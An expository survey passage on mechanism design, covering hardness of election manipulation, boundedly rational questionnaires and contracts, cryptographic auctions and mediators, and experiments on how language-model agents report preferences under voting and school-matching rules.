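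Gasarch suggests replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps. This would still imply that manipulating some elections takes more than polynomial time, but a designer couldn't use it to choose a safe number of candidates, because it doesn't specify $c$. If $c$ were ½, the bound for 400 variables would be only about a million steps. The original hypothesis has a similar weakness, because it doesn't specify the constant in its exponent.

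In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that practical satisfiability solvers already use. These solvers are not guaranteed to be fast on every formula, but a manipulator only needs to solve the election at hand.

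## Questionnaires and contracts built on limited reasoning

People often miss a profitable lie that a computer would find at once, so a designer can rely on their limited reasoning without using an NP-hard problem. Economists have modelled questionnaires and contracts that depend on puzzles small enough to solve on paper, and in one case they tested whether volunteers got stuck where the theory predicted.

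### Rules that show only some people how to lie

The hostess of a bar in Tel Aviv once told a visitor that when the bar was full, he could come in only if he was meeting a friend inside. So he said that he was. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, use this story to show that a published rule can teach people which lie to tell. They ask when a centre can word its rules so that only the people it wants to accept find a lie that works. (In Green and Laffont's model, each type has a fixed set of possible lies, whatever the wording.)

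In one example, a committee wants to hire people with consistent preferences. It asks candidates to compare three plans, a, b and c, two at a time. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a is inconsistent. The committee can't check the answers, but it announces that they must obey four rules:

1. If you prefer a to b and b to c, you must prefer a to c.
2. If you prefer b to a and c to b, you must prefer c to a.
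3. If you prefer a to both b and c, you must prefer c to b.
4. If you prefer c to both a and b, you must prefer a to b.

The only answers that obey all four are the rankings with b first or last.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that candidates start from the truth. If their real preferences break a rule, they change the answer in the second half of that rule and check the result against all the rules. If it still fails, they go back to the truth and try another rule that they had broken. If nothing works, they give up. Three candidates fare as follows:

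- Alice ranks the plans a, c, b. She passes by being honest.
- Bob ranks them a, b, c, which breaks rule 3. He switches b and c to comply, and passes with Alice's ranking.
- Carol prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, which breaks only rule 1. She changes her last answer to comply. This gives her Bob's ranking, which fails.

A candidate with the opposite cycle fails in the same way, so the committee accepts exactly the consistent candidates. But Bob has to lie. Glazer and Rubinstein's results imply that no rules of this kind would let all the consistent candidates pass honestly and still keep Carol out, so the revelation principle fails here.

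If Carol treats her failed answers as a new starting point and applies rule 3 to them, as Bob did, she also ends up with Alice's ranking and passes. Rewording the rules can't prevent this. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a centre can screen out people who keep amending their answers only if it could also have found rules that let everyone it wants to accept pass honestly.

Such rules exist for some other goals. Suppose an employer asks three yes-or-no questions and wants people who would give the same answer to all three. Each of these rulebooks accepts only yes-yes-yes and no-no-no:

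| Rulebook | Who finds an acceptable answer |
|---|---|
| Answers 2 and 3 must match answer 1 | Everyone |
| Answer 2 must match answer 1, and answer 3 must match answer 2 | Everyone except people whose real answers are yes-no-no or no-yes-yes |
| With the questions in a circle, if two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer must match the second of them | Only people whose real answers are all the same |

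Under the third rulebook, someone whose true answers are yes-no-no changes them to yes-yes-no, which also fails. Further changes lead to no-yes-no, no-yes-yes, no-no-yes and yes-no-yes, then back to yes-no-no. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a circle of lies.

This person can get out of the circle by trying all eight combinations of answers, but never by amending answers one at a time. Software could also handle much longer questionnaires. Glazer and Rubinstein show that whenever suitable rules exist, the centre can use rules that each exclude exactly one combination of answers. With 1,000 such rules, a program has to test at most 1,001 combinations to find one that passes.

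### A test with volunteers

Glazer and Rubinstein tested their assumptions in an online experiment with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first said whether they went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then saw six rules and had to imagine that they could enter a lottery only if their answers obeyed all of them. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers obeyed all six rules.

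| First answers | Participants | Gave acceptable answers | Median time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already obeyed the rules | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Could be corrected by following a broken rule | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Could not be corrected this way | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

The order was as predicted, and 68 per cent of the people in the middle group who passed chose the answers that the rules pointed to. But the screening was poor. The model predicts that everyone in the first two groups will pass and that nobody in the third will. Only 63 per cent of the first two groups combined passed, and 36 per cent of the third did, where random guessing would have given 25 per cent. A fifth of the people who only had to repeat their first answers failed. In a further experiment with a circle of lies, 34 per cent of the people the rules should have kept out passed.

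### Questionnaires with hidden criteria

A centre can also keep its criteria secret. Glazer and Rubinstein (2014), in *Complex Questionnaires*, consider applicants who don't know which answers the centre accepts, but who notice patterns in the answers of people it has accepted. Honest applicants tell the truth, while cheats ignore it and choose at random among the answers that fit the patterns they have noticed. A level 1 cheat notices when one answer determines another, and a level 2 cheat also notices when two answers together determine a third.

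For example, suppose a university wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If it asks about each field directly, a level 1 cheat notices that accepted applicants who say no to one field always say yes to the other two, and can use this pattern to be accepted every time.

The university could instead ask whether applicants know three books: *Sex and Reason*, by a scholar of law and economics; *The Book Club Murder*, by a scholar of law and history; and *Which Road to the Past?*, by an economic historian. In the model, scholars know a book if they are interested in both of its author's fields. Someone interested in two fields knows one book, someone interested in all three knows every book, and everyone else knows none. No single answer determines another, so a level 1 cheat thinks all eight combinations are possible and succeeds half the time. A level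 2 cheat notices that any two answers determine the third, and always succeeds.

Four more questions reduce the level 1 cheat's chance to a third. Each applies to exactly one of the four acceptable combinations of interests. A cheat who says yes to one of them can work out all the other answers. But saying no to all four also fits the patterns. That leaves eight ways to answer the questions about books, and the university accepts none of them. So only four of the 12 sets of answers that look possible are right.

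The cheat's chances fall rapidly as the number of acceptable profiles grows. If there are ten, the centre can ask twenty questions, each about whether the applicant has one of five of these profiles. The five differ from question to question, but one profile is included in all twenty. For any two questions, each of the four possible pairs of answers then occurs among the acceptable profiles, so a level 1 cheat notices no pattern. More than a million sets of answers look possible to the cheat and at most ten are right, so the cheat succeeds about once in 100,000 tries.

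A cheat who reasons at a high enough level still always succeeds. With ten acceptable profiles, level 9 is enough for any questionnaire. Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that cheats can't copy a complete set of accepted answers. If one successful applicant posted their answers online, others could copy them and pass without any reasoning. Glazer and Rubinstein further assume that cheats can't work backwards from the questions to the desired profile. A program that recognized the books' authors and inferred what the university was looking for would therefore defeat the questionnaire too.

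### Contracts that people can't piece together

In *A Model of Complex Contracts* (Jakobsen 2018), the designer hides the mechanism itself, although every clause in the contract is true and easy to understand. The reader can combine only $K$ clauses at a time. After each step, they remember which outcomes each report might still lead to, but forget everything else they have deduced. Jakobsen compares this to solving a Sudoku one square at a time, where a player gets stuck when the next square requires combining too many facts.

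Suppose an employer assigns morning, afternoon and night shifts. All workers like mornings best and nights least, and none has a better option elsewhere than working nights. The employer wants experienced workers on nights and trainees on mornings, but can't tell who is experienced. If the contract states this rule plainly, everyone claims to be a trainee.

There are nine ways to assign a shift to each of the two claims. Jakobsen's contract has eight clauses, each of which excludes one assignment that the employer doesn't want, so together they leave only the intended one. For example, one clause rules out the assignment that gives experienced workers afternoons and trainees nights. But to rule out nights for trainees altogether, a worker has to combine three clauses, one for each shift that experienced workers might get.

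A worker who can combine only two clauses therefore thinks that either claim could lead to any shift. Jakobsen assumes that people who are unsure expect the worst, which is the night shift whatever they claim. Lying then seems no better than telling the truth, and the contract relies on workers being honest when they see no difference. Since everyone ranks the shifts the same way, no belief could make honesty strictly better for both types. Jakobsen also analyses contracts that do make honesty strictly better, which are possible when preferences differ in suitable ways, but they allow fewer outcomes and work only with less skilful readers.

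If workers understood the contract perfectly, the employer could only give each type its favourite of the shifts on offer. When nobody has an attractive alternative job, a complex contract can achieve any assignment of shifts. Better alternatives limit which assignments are possible. Suppose trainees could find other work that they prefer to nights but not to afternoons. The contract then has to make clear that trainees never work nights, or they won't sign. But experienced workers would then claim to be trainees, unless the contract also rules out nights for experienced workers. The employer can still give experienced workers afternoons and trainees mornings, but only if workers can't combine even two clauses.

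In the original example, the contract fails completely once workers can combine three clauses, because they can then work out the whole assignment, and everyone claims to be a trainee and gets the morning shift. Jakobsen proves that no other contract with the same possible reports would do better. With such workers, the employer may end up worse off than with an open contract that puts everyone on the same shift. In Conitzer and Sandholm's team example, by contrast, a manager who finds the lie only brings welfare back to the best level a truthful mechanism can achieve.

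Jakobsen points out that the employer can raise the limit by adding reports that nobody needs. With five extra job titles, the contract has 2,186 clauses, and a worker has to combine 729 of them to rule out anything. The cost of writing such a long contract might have deterred employers, but AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* describes how AI could draft detailed contracts cheaply, including clauses for cases that people would never think of. However, a worker could also use software to read the contract. Each clause excludes one assignment, so a program can read the list once and cross out the excluded assignments, and a person can do the same for the original eight clauses with a pencil and a three-by-three grid.

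### When a confusing mechanism is still safe for the designer

Glazer, Rubinstein and Jakobsen all specify how people reason, and their designs can fail when people reason differently. Li and Dworczak study guarantees that hold whichever strategy confused people choose from those they can't rule out. More sophisticated people rule out more strategies, so the designer's guaranteed payoff may rise but can't fall.

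The example is a trading platform, with the amounts here multiplied by 90. Trader A values an asset at 0 or 60, and trader B values it at 30 or 90. Either can buy or sell one unit, and the buyer pays the platform a fee of 30 on top of the price. A's and B's values are 0 and 30 with a probability of 40 per cent, 60 and 90 with a probability of 40 per cent, 0 and 90 with a probability of 10 per cent, and 60 and 30 with a probability of 10 per cent.

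Li and Dworczak assume that people recognize one strategy as better than another only if its worst result is at least as good as the other's best. In the best simple mechanism, the platform asks A to sell at 0 and, if A refuses, asks B to sell at 30. No trade occurs when the values are 60 and 90, so the platform's expected profit is 18.

The platform can do better by giving A a second chance to sell, at 60, if B refuses. This confuses an A who values the asset at 0. Accepting the first offer yields nothing. Refusing it yields 60 if B refuses too, but if B sells, A has to pay 60 for the asset. An A who calculates the odds sees that refusing loses 36 on average and accepts the first offer. Whichever A chooses, a trade takes place and the platform earns 30.

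But the platform needs a trader who is willing to take part despite the possible loss. If every choice a confused trader might make must leave them at least as well off as staying away, no mechanism is guaranteed to beat the simple one.

More generally, complexity can help when keeping a mechanism simple for one type of participant limits what the designer can do for the others. For example, if a few voters might not prefer the candidates closest to their own position, a rule that is simple for everyone may have to be a dictatorship. The designer may prefer a rule that picks the median voter's favourite, which is simple for the rest but confuses those few.

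Complex mechanisms offer no such guarantee if only a few incentive constraints matter. Suppose the designer has to stop each type from imitating only one other type, such as the one with the next lower value, and these links form a tree. If the designer's best payoff under these constraints is no higher than under the best simple mechanism, no complex mechanism can guarantee more. Single-item auctions meet this condition under standard assumptions about bidders' values. If a seller has one buyer and a unique best price, and the buyer can't lose money by taking part, Li and Dworczak prove that any complex mechanism that sometimes earns more than posting that price must sometimes earn less.

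Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people recognize some best strategies and miss others. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* describes an experiment in which John Kagel and colleagues gave each bidder a known value for a prize. The price was within one step of the theoretical prediction 76 per cent of the time in ascending auctions, but at most 20 per cent of the time in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is also a best strategy. Second-price auction prices were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds. Li and Dworczak suggest a similar experiment to test whether jump bids raise an auctioneer's revenue.

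### Screening out false claims and profiting from confusion

Some of these designs protect the centre from liars, but others harm people who have done nothing wrong. The hidden questionnaire is the easiest to defend because it always treats honest applicants correctly, and only cheats have to guess. The published rules are harder to defend because Bob deserves the job but can get it only by lying. In the experiment, many people whom the rules should have accepted failed, and many whom they should have rejected passed, so such a test partly selects for skill at puzzles.

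Li and Dworczak describe a bet at the other extreme. The designer offers to pay someone a large sum if a coin lands heads and takes the same sum if it lands tails, but the coin almost always lands tails. A person who compares only the best and worst cases can't rule the bet out, and the designer loses nothing if they refuse. Anyone who considers the odds refuses, so all the profit comes from people who ignore the odds. Li and Dworczak concede that such a crude offer may seem unlikely to work, but note that sellers often present customers with unattractive options.

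Jakobsen's contract is less extreme, because workers never get a shift that is worse than their alternative to signing. But experienced workers would choose differently if they understood it, and Jakobsen (2020), in the published version of *A Model of Complex Contracts*, writes that the designer "manipulates the agent into believing truthful reporting is optimal". The service that matches American medical students to their first jobs also once told students that honesty was their best strategy when it wasn't. It has since changed its method, and honesty is now best for practical purposes. Yet *Designing Simple Mechanisms* reports that 17 per cent of graduating students in one survey said they had submitted an untruthful ranking. Some may have misunderstood the system, but designers who exploit misplaced trust also give people a reason to doubt mechanisms where honesty is the best strategy.

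Complexity can also raise efficiency. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, found in field and laboratory experiments that workers ignored some features of complicated pay schemes and worked harder than fully rational workers would have. The extra effort made the outcome more efficient, but the workers had to supply it, so they were not necessarily better off.

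Mistaken beliefs do not always lead to exploitation. Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, study people who use a wrong model to predict the results of their work. Under mild restrictions, these people still have correct beliefs about what happens under the contract they accept, so the employer's best contract doesn't exploit them. Jakobsen also gives a case in which both sides want the same thing. A company that wants employees to choose the right medical insurance can write the clauses so that someone who understands only one clause still makes a good choice.

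The hidden questionnaire and the shift contract would both fail if participants had a short, accurate summary of them. An honest applicant doesn't need to know which answers a university accepts, but workers need to know which shift they are agreeing to. The employer gains only if they don't find out before they sign.

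## Protocols that rest on cryptographic hardness

A short program can defeat Glazer and Rubinstein's questionnaires or Jakobsen's contract, and a voting rule that is NP-hard to manipulate may still be easy to manipulate in most elections. Cryptography aims for problems that computers almost always fail to solve. Researchers have used such problems to replace a trusted mediator in two-player games and to stop an auctioneer from inventing bids.

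### Making a hard problem on purpose

The problem that a manipulator has to solve in an election arises from the other voters' ballots without anyone choosing it, so it may happen to be easy. In cryptography, by contrast, the honest side creates the problem by choosing a secret at random.

When the powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat. Someone who picks the secret exponent 7 can publish the remainder 13. To recover the secret, an attacker has to find an exponent that gives 13, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. This is trivial with 23, but for suitable primes with 600 digits nobody has published a practical method for ordinary computers, although computing the remainder from the exponent is still quick.

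For a given prime, the typical case is about as hard as the worst one. An attacker who could find one exponent in a hundred could find them all by multiplying the published number by random powers of 2 until an attempt succeeds, then subtracting that power's exponent from the result. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee that typical cases are hard. But nobody has proved that discrete logarithms are hard to find, and P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove it.

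### Two players without a mediator

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, use the game of Chicken as their example. Two players, here called Petra and Hugo, each choose at the same moment whether to yield or dare. Petra's payoff comes first:

| | Hugo yields | Hugo dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Petra yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Petra dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

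In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and each strategy is a best reply to the other. The game of Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player tosses a separate coin to choose and gets 2.5 on average. If the players instead toss one shared coin to decide who dares, each gets 3 on average.

A mediator can do better by choosing at random among three pairs of moves: both yield, only Petra dares, or only Hugo dares. The mediator privately tells each player their own move. If Petra hears "yield", Hugo is equally likely to yield or dare, so she expects 2.5 from either move and has no reason to disobey. If she hears "dare", she knows that Hugo will yield, and she gets 5 by daring. On average each player gets 3⅓.

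This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a probability distribution $s$ over pairs of moves such that nobody gains by disobeying their own recommendation while the other player obeys. For Petra, this means that for every move $a$ she might hear and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_b s(a,b)\,u_1(a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_b s(a,b)\,u_1(a',b),$$

where $b$ runs over Hugo's moves.

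Imre Bárány proved that two players with unlimited computing power cannot generally replace the mediator by talking to each other first. Their payoffs are always averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs, so in Chicken they can't both get more than 3. Dodis and colleagues proved that players with limited computing power can match any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game if secure two-party protocols exist.

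In a computational Nash equilibrium, both players' strategies run in time polynomial in a security parameter $k$, such as the length of a key, and neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time strategy. A gain is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $k$. The definition must allow tiny gains because a player might guess the key.

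For a short list of equally likely pairs, the protocol works as follows:

1. Petra shuffles the three pairs, encrypts every move separately and sends Hugo the list.
2. Hugo picks a pair at random. He re-encrypts Petra's move from that pair, so that she can't recognize which one it was, and sends it back.
3. Petra decrypts it and learns her move. She then reveals all of Hugo's moves in their shuffled order, along with the random numbers she used to encrypt them.
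4. Hugo looks up his move in the pair he picked and checks that Petra encrypted it correctly.

The ElGamal scheme, for example, allows re-encryption. Petra publishes $h = g^x$ and keeps $x$ secret. An encryption of a move $m$ is the pair $(g^r,\, m h^r)$ for a random $r$. Hugo picks his own random $t$ and multiplies the two parts by $g^t$ and $h^t$, which gives a fresh encryption of the same move.

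Petra and Hugo also exchange zero-knowledge proofs, which show that they followed the steps and reveal nothing else. Petra still learns her move before Hugo learns his, so she might quit when she is told to yield. To deter this, the protocol has Hugo dare if he catches Petra cheating or quitting. She can then get at most 1, while obeying would have given her an expected 2.5.

In Chicken, Hugo would willingly carry out this threat, because he gets 5 if Petra yields. In other games the punishment might also hurt the punisher, which would make the threat empty. Dodis and colleagues say that their theorem extends to a stricter kind of equilibrium for every "interesting" correlated-equilibrium payoff. But *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, proves that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.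 *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a variant of the original protocol that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria.

If Hugo could break the encryption, he would always pick the pair in which he dares and Petra yields. He would get 5 and Petra 1, and she couldn't prove that his choice wasn't random. Their combined payoff would fall from 6⅔ to 6. Petra couldn't do the same to Hugo, however fast her computer was, because the re-encrypted move contains no trace of the pair it came from.

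### An auctioneer who might cheat

The second-price auction gives bidders a reason to bid honestly, but the seller can gain by lying about the bids. If the bids are 5 and 10, the winner should pay 5. A seller who talks to each bidder privately could claim that the other bid was 9, and the winner could not tell.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the seller does best by following the rules, even when free to deviate in any way that no single bidder can detect. They consider revenue-maximizing auctions in which only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution. No such auction is sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once:

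| Auction, with a reserve price | Sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is credible because winners pay their own bids, which the seller can't misreport to them. In an ascending auction, the seller can pretend that a rival is still bidding, but the real bidder may then drop out. The fake rival has the same effect as a higher reserve price (the lowest price the seller accepts). Since the reserve is already at its most profitable level, the seller can't expect to gain from inventing a rival.

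*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible when only the seller knows what the item costs them. An ascending auction can still be credible in that case.

An ascending auction may need many rounds, but an online advertising auction has to finish before the page loads. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major ad exchanges have switched from second-price to first-price auctions because advertisers wanted transparency, and shows that cryptography makes a fast, truthful alternative possible.

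### Sealed bids that the seller can't change

A commitment lets a sender fix a number without revealing it, then later open the commitment to prove what the number was. In the Pedersen scheme, the receiver chooses a secret exponent, raises $g$ to it, and publishes the result, $h$. To commit to $m$, the sender picks a random $r$ and sends $g^m h^r$.

In the earlier example, $g = 2$ and a bidder with the secret exponent 7 publishes $h = 13$. A seller committing to a fake bid of 3 might pick $r = 5$ and send $2^3 \cdot 13^5$, which leaves a remainder of 9. Every bid from 0 to 10 produces a 9 with exactly one choice of $r$, so the commitment reveals nothing about the bid. But a seller who discovered the exponent could open the same commitment as a bid of 9, with $r = 1$. Opening the commitment in two ways is as hard as finding the exponent, because anyone who has both openings can calculate the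 exponent as $(3-9)/(1-5)$, which is 7 in arithmetic modulo 11, the number of distinct powers of $g$.

Ferreira and Weinberg's auction has two rounds:

1. Each bidder commits to a bid, and the seller forwards all the commitments to everyone.
2. Each bidder opens their commitment, and the seller forwards the opened bids.

If all values come from the same distribution, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve price, whichever is larger. Anyone who fails to open a commitment pays a fine to the winner. With Pedersen commitments, bidders must also publish their numbers $h$ beforehand but can reuse them in later auctions.

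The fine is necessary because the seller can submit fake bids and open only the useful ones. Suppose the only real bidder is equally likely to value the item at 1 or 2, and wins ties. An honest seller sets a reserve of 1 and earns 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2, opens it if the real bid is 2, and otherwise keeps it sealed. Without a fine, this earns 1.5 on average. With a fine of 1, keeping the bid sealed earns nothing, so the average falls to 1. The auction can't simply restart when a bid stays sealed, because the seller would already know the real bids.

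How large the fine must be depends on how likely very high values are. Ferreira and Weinberg's main theorem applies when every bidder's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, which means that

$$\frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)}$$

never falls as $x$ rises, where $f$ is the density and $F(x)$ the probability of a value of at most $x$. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all qualify. It is then enough to fine each unopened bid the reserve price that would be best if the winner were the only bidder. The auction earns as much as the best truthful one, bidders have a reason to be honest, and the seller cannot gain by any undetectable deviation without breaking the commitments.

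For example, if a single bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve is ½ and an honest seller earns 0.25 on average. Without fines, a seller with many fake bids could open the highest one below the bidder's value and earn almost 0.375. With a fine of ½, one fake bid at 0.8 earns 0.16, and a second at 0.65 raises this only to about 0.18.

The guarantee weakens when the distribution of bidders' values has a heavier tail. For an intermediate class of distributions, the fine has to grow with the number of bidders, and the seller may still gain slightly by cheating. No fine works if the probability that a value exceeds $x$ is $1/x$. Any single price of at least 1 then earns 1 on average, but a seller who submits ten very high, widely spaced fake bids can earn at least 9.8 on average. The bidder's value hardly ever reaches the lowest of these bids, so the seller hardly ever pays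 a fine.

Honesty is each bidder's best strategy whatever the others' values are, as long as the others are honest too. It is not quite a dominant strategy, because a rival could plan to keep their own bid sealed if they see one particular commitment.

This protocol relies on the seller's computation being limited. In the example with values of 1 and 2, a seller who could break the commitments would earn 1.5 by opening the fake 2 as a 1 whenever that helps. A bidder with the same ability would gain nothing when the others are honest, because bidding their true value is best even after seeing everyone else's bids.

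### Why elections are different

Commitments prevent the seller from cheating, but bidders have a reason to bid truthfully only because of the payment rule. An election usually has no payments, and sealing the ballots doesn't make the voting rule strategy-proof.

Cryptography can't easily hide which false ballots would get a voter a better result, because the voter can test any false ballot by counting it with the other votes, whereas someone who intercepts an encrypted message lacks the key to read it. If the centre hides the other voters' ballots until voting ends, the voter has to guess them, but can still use polls to do so.

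To prevent such tests, the centre would have to make a ballot's effect depend on a secret. Honest voters then wouldn't know what effect their own ballots had, and anyone who knew the secret could use it to help a candidate.

Commitments are more useful for controlling the centre. When Conitzer and Sandholm's preround takes place after the vote, for instance, an official could choose pairings that favour a friend and claim to have drawn them at random. To prevent this, the official and several voters could each commit to a random number before the vote and reveal it afterwards, and the sum of the numbers could determine the pairings. But the last person to reveal their number could refuse after seeing the others, so this procedure would also need a penalty for refusing.

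### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

The Pedersen and ElGamal schemes both fail if discrete logarithms are easy to find. Dodis and colleagues' protocol can also use the Goldwasser-Micali scheme, which fails if large numbers are easy to factor. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and didn't name the affected schemes.

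The US National Security Agency (NSA) had published an advisory about the discoveries three days earlier. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from it that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be safe for now. Elliptic curves use points on a curve instead of the remainders in the example above, but an attacker must still find a secret exponent. Pedersen commitments and ElGamal encryption often use such curves, so if Valsorda is right, both protocols need different settings or schemes. His inference is unconfirmed, and Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that an algorithm isn't insecure just because the NSA tells organizations to check for it.

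The auction is the easier of the two to repair. A seller or bidder can commit to a bid by publishing a hash, which is a short string computed from the bid and a long random number. Cook (2026) argues in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that hash functions such as SHA-256 have little mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. A hash hides the bid only from people with limited computing power, but Ferreira and Weinberg say that perfect hiding isn't crucial to their results.

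Replacing the mediator takes more structure, because the players have to compute with encrypted moves. One option is to use protocols based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's models also found a new attack on some structured lattices, but it needs a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. It also mentions slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers, which use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

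A new scheme can also fail even if the problem behind it is hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find flaws in eight published constructions. One was a lattice-based commitment that can be opened to any message, so a seller who used it could open a fake bid to any price. Another was an electronic voting protocol that failed to stop voters from proving how they had voted. In each case, the flaw left the underlying assumption intact.

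*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. This matters less for these protocols, because breaking a commitment after the auction has ended, or decrypting a move after both players have made theirs, doesn't change the result. But bidders who reuse their published numbers give the seller much longer than one auction to find the exponents, so they should replace those numbers often.

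## What AI participants do in manipulable mechanisms

A seller has to break the cryptography to cheat in an auction with sealed commitments. Most of the other mechanisms described so far are easier to manipulate. An election with six candidates allows only 720 possible ballots, and a program that knows the other votes can try every ballot almost instantly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write and run such a program, and researchers now study them as bidders, voters and applicants acting for people. In experiments, the models readily manipulate some mechanisms and report honestly in others.

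### Three reasons for an honest report

An AI system may fail to manipulate because it can't find a false report that helps. It may also try to manipulate and pick a false report that doesn't help. Or its training and instructions may lead it to be honest even when it knows a profitable lie. Each reason predicts something different as models improve:

| Why the system doesn't manipulate | Better models in a manipulable mechanism | Better models in a strategy-proof mechanism |
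|---|---|---|
| It can't find the lie | Start to lie profitably | Stay honest |
| It tries and makes a mistake | Replace harmful lies with profitable ones | Stop lying |
| It is honest by training or instruction | Stay honest | Stay honest |

An honest ballot alone doesn't show whether an AI system voted honestly because it couldn't find a lie that would benefit it or for some other reason. A tester can ask the same system which ballot would serve it best. If it identifies a beneficial lie but still votes honestly, its honesty isn't due to an inability to find one.

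*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test along these lines. The model receives a ranking of the candidates, everyone else's ballots and one of five voting rules, and a separate program tries every possible ballot to find the best one. The test counts how often the model casts a false ballot that gets a better result by its ranking, how often it casts one that doesn't help although another would, and how often it casts one when none could help. Each election is repeated with different prompts, some asking for sincere votes and others for strategic ones. The plan is to run 600 elections with four models and four prompts, for 9,600 responses, but the June 2026 paper gives no model scores.

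### Five matching rules

Matching markets, which assign students to schools or job seekers to companies, already provide such scores. Five common rules are easiest to compare with an example. Suppose three schools have one place each, and three students rank them as follows:

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Bram | Park | Lake | Hill |
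| Cleo | Hill | Park | Lake |

Park gives priority to Cleo, then Bram, then Ada. Hill gives priority to Ada, then Cleo, then Bram. If all three students are honest, the rules work like this:

- Under random serial dictatorship, the students take turns in a random order, and each picks their favourite remaining school.
- Under the Boston rule, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first, and its decisions are final. Bram gets Park, Cleo gets Hill, and Ada is left with Lake.
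- Under deferred acceptance, a school holds a place for its best applicant so far but can change its mind. Bram displaces Ada at Park, Ada then displaces Cleo at Hill, and Cleo displaces Bram at Park. Ada ends up at Hill, Bram at Lake and Cleo at Park.
- Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. Ada has top priority at Hill and Cleo at Park, but each prefers the other's school, so they swap. Bram gets Lake.
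- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance looks for applications that displaced someone and then failed anyway, such as Bram's application to Park. It removes them and starts again. Ada then gets Park, Cleo gets Hill, and Bram still gets Lake.

Serial dictatorship, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are strategy-proof for the students. The Boston rule isn't, because Ada could have got Hill by ranking it first. Students can also gain from some lies under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but those lies are harder to find.

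### Where language models lied

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for applicants under these rules. Each market had five applicants and five places, so an agent could choose from 120 possible rankings. Every agent knew the rules and everyone's preferences. The researchers used five sets of preferences, presented the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran 100 trials of each combination.

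| Rule | Honest reports by language models | Honest reports by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | About 70% |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance are averages over the two sets of preferences in which participants can gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule. The models and the people were given the same instructions for these rules. The comparison between them is less exact for serial dictatorship because the instructions differed.

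Agents lied most under the Boston rule, where liars often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. So the near-perfect honesty under deferred acceptance can't come from a general unwillingness to lie. However, Hoshino and colleagues did not check what each liar would have got by being honest while the others' reports stayed the same, so some of the gains may have come from other agents' lies.

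Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lies often backfired, even in markets where a better lie existed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or reasoned too elaborately about it. Either way, the 87 per cent honesty rate is a poor guide to how stronger models would behave, because a program could test all 120 rankings.

Gemini made clearer mistakes under top trading cycles. It was honest only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time in most settings, although no lie can help under this rule. In some of the job markets, fewer than half of the trials ended in an efficient matching, where no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Honest reports would always have produced one. Othman and Sandholm warned about this danger from arbitrary reports, which arose here even though nobody had a reason to lie.

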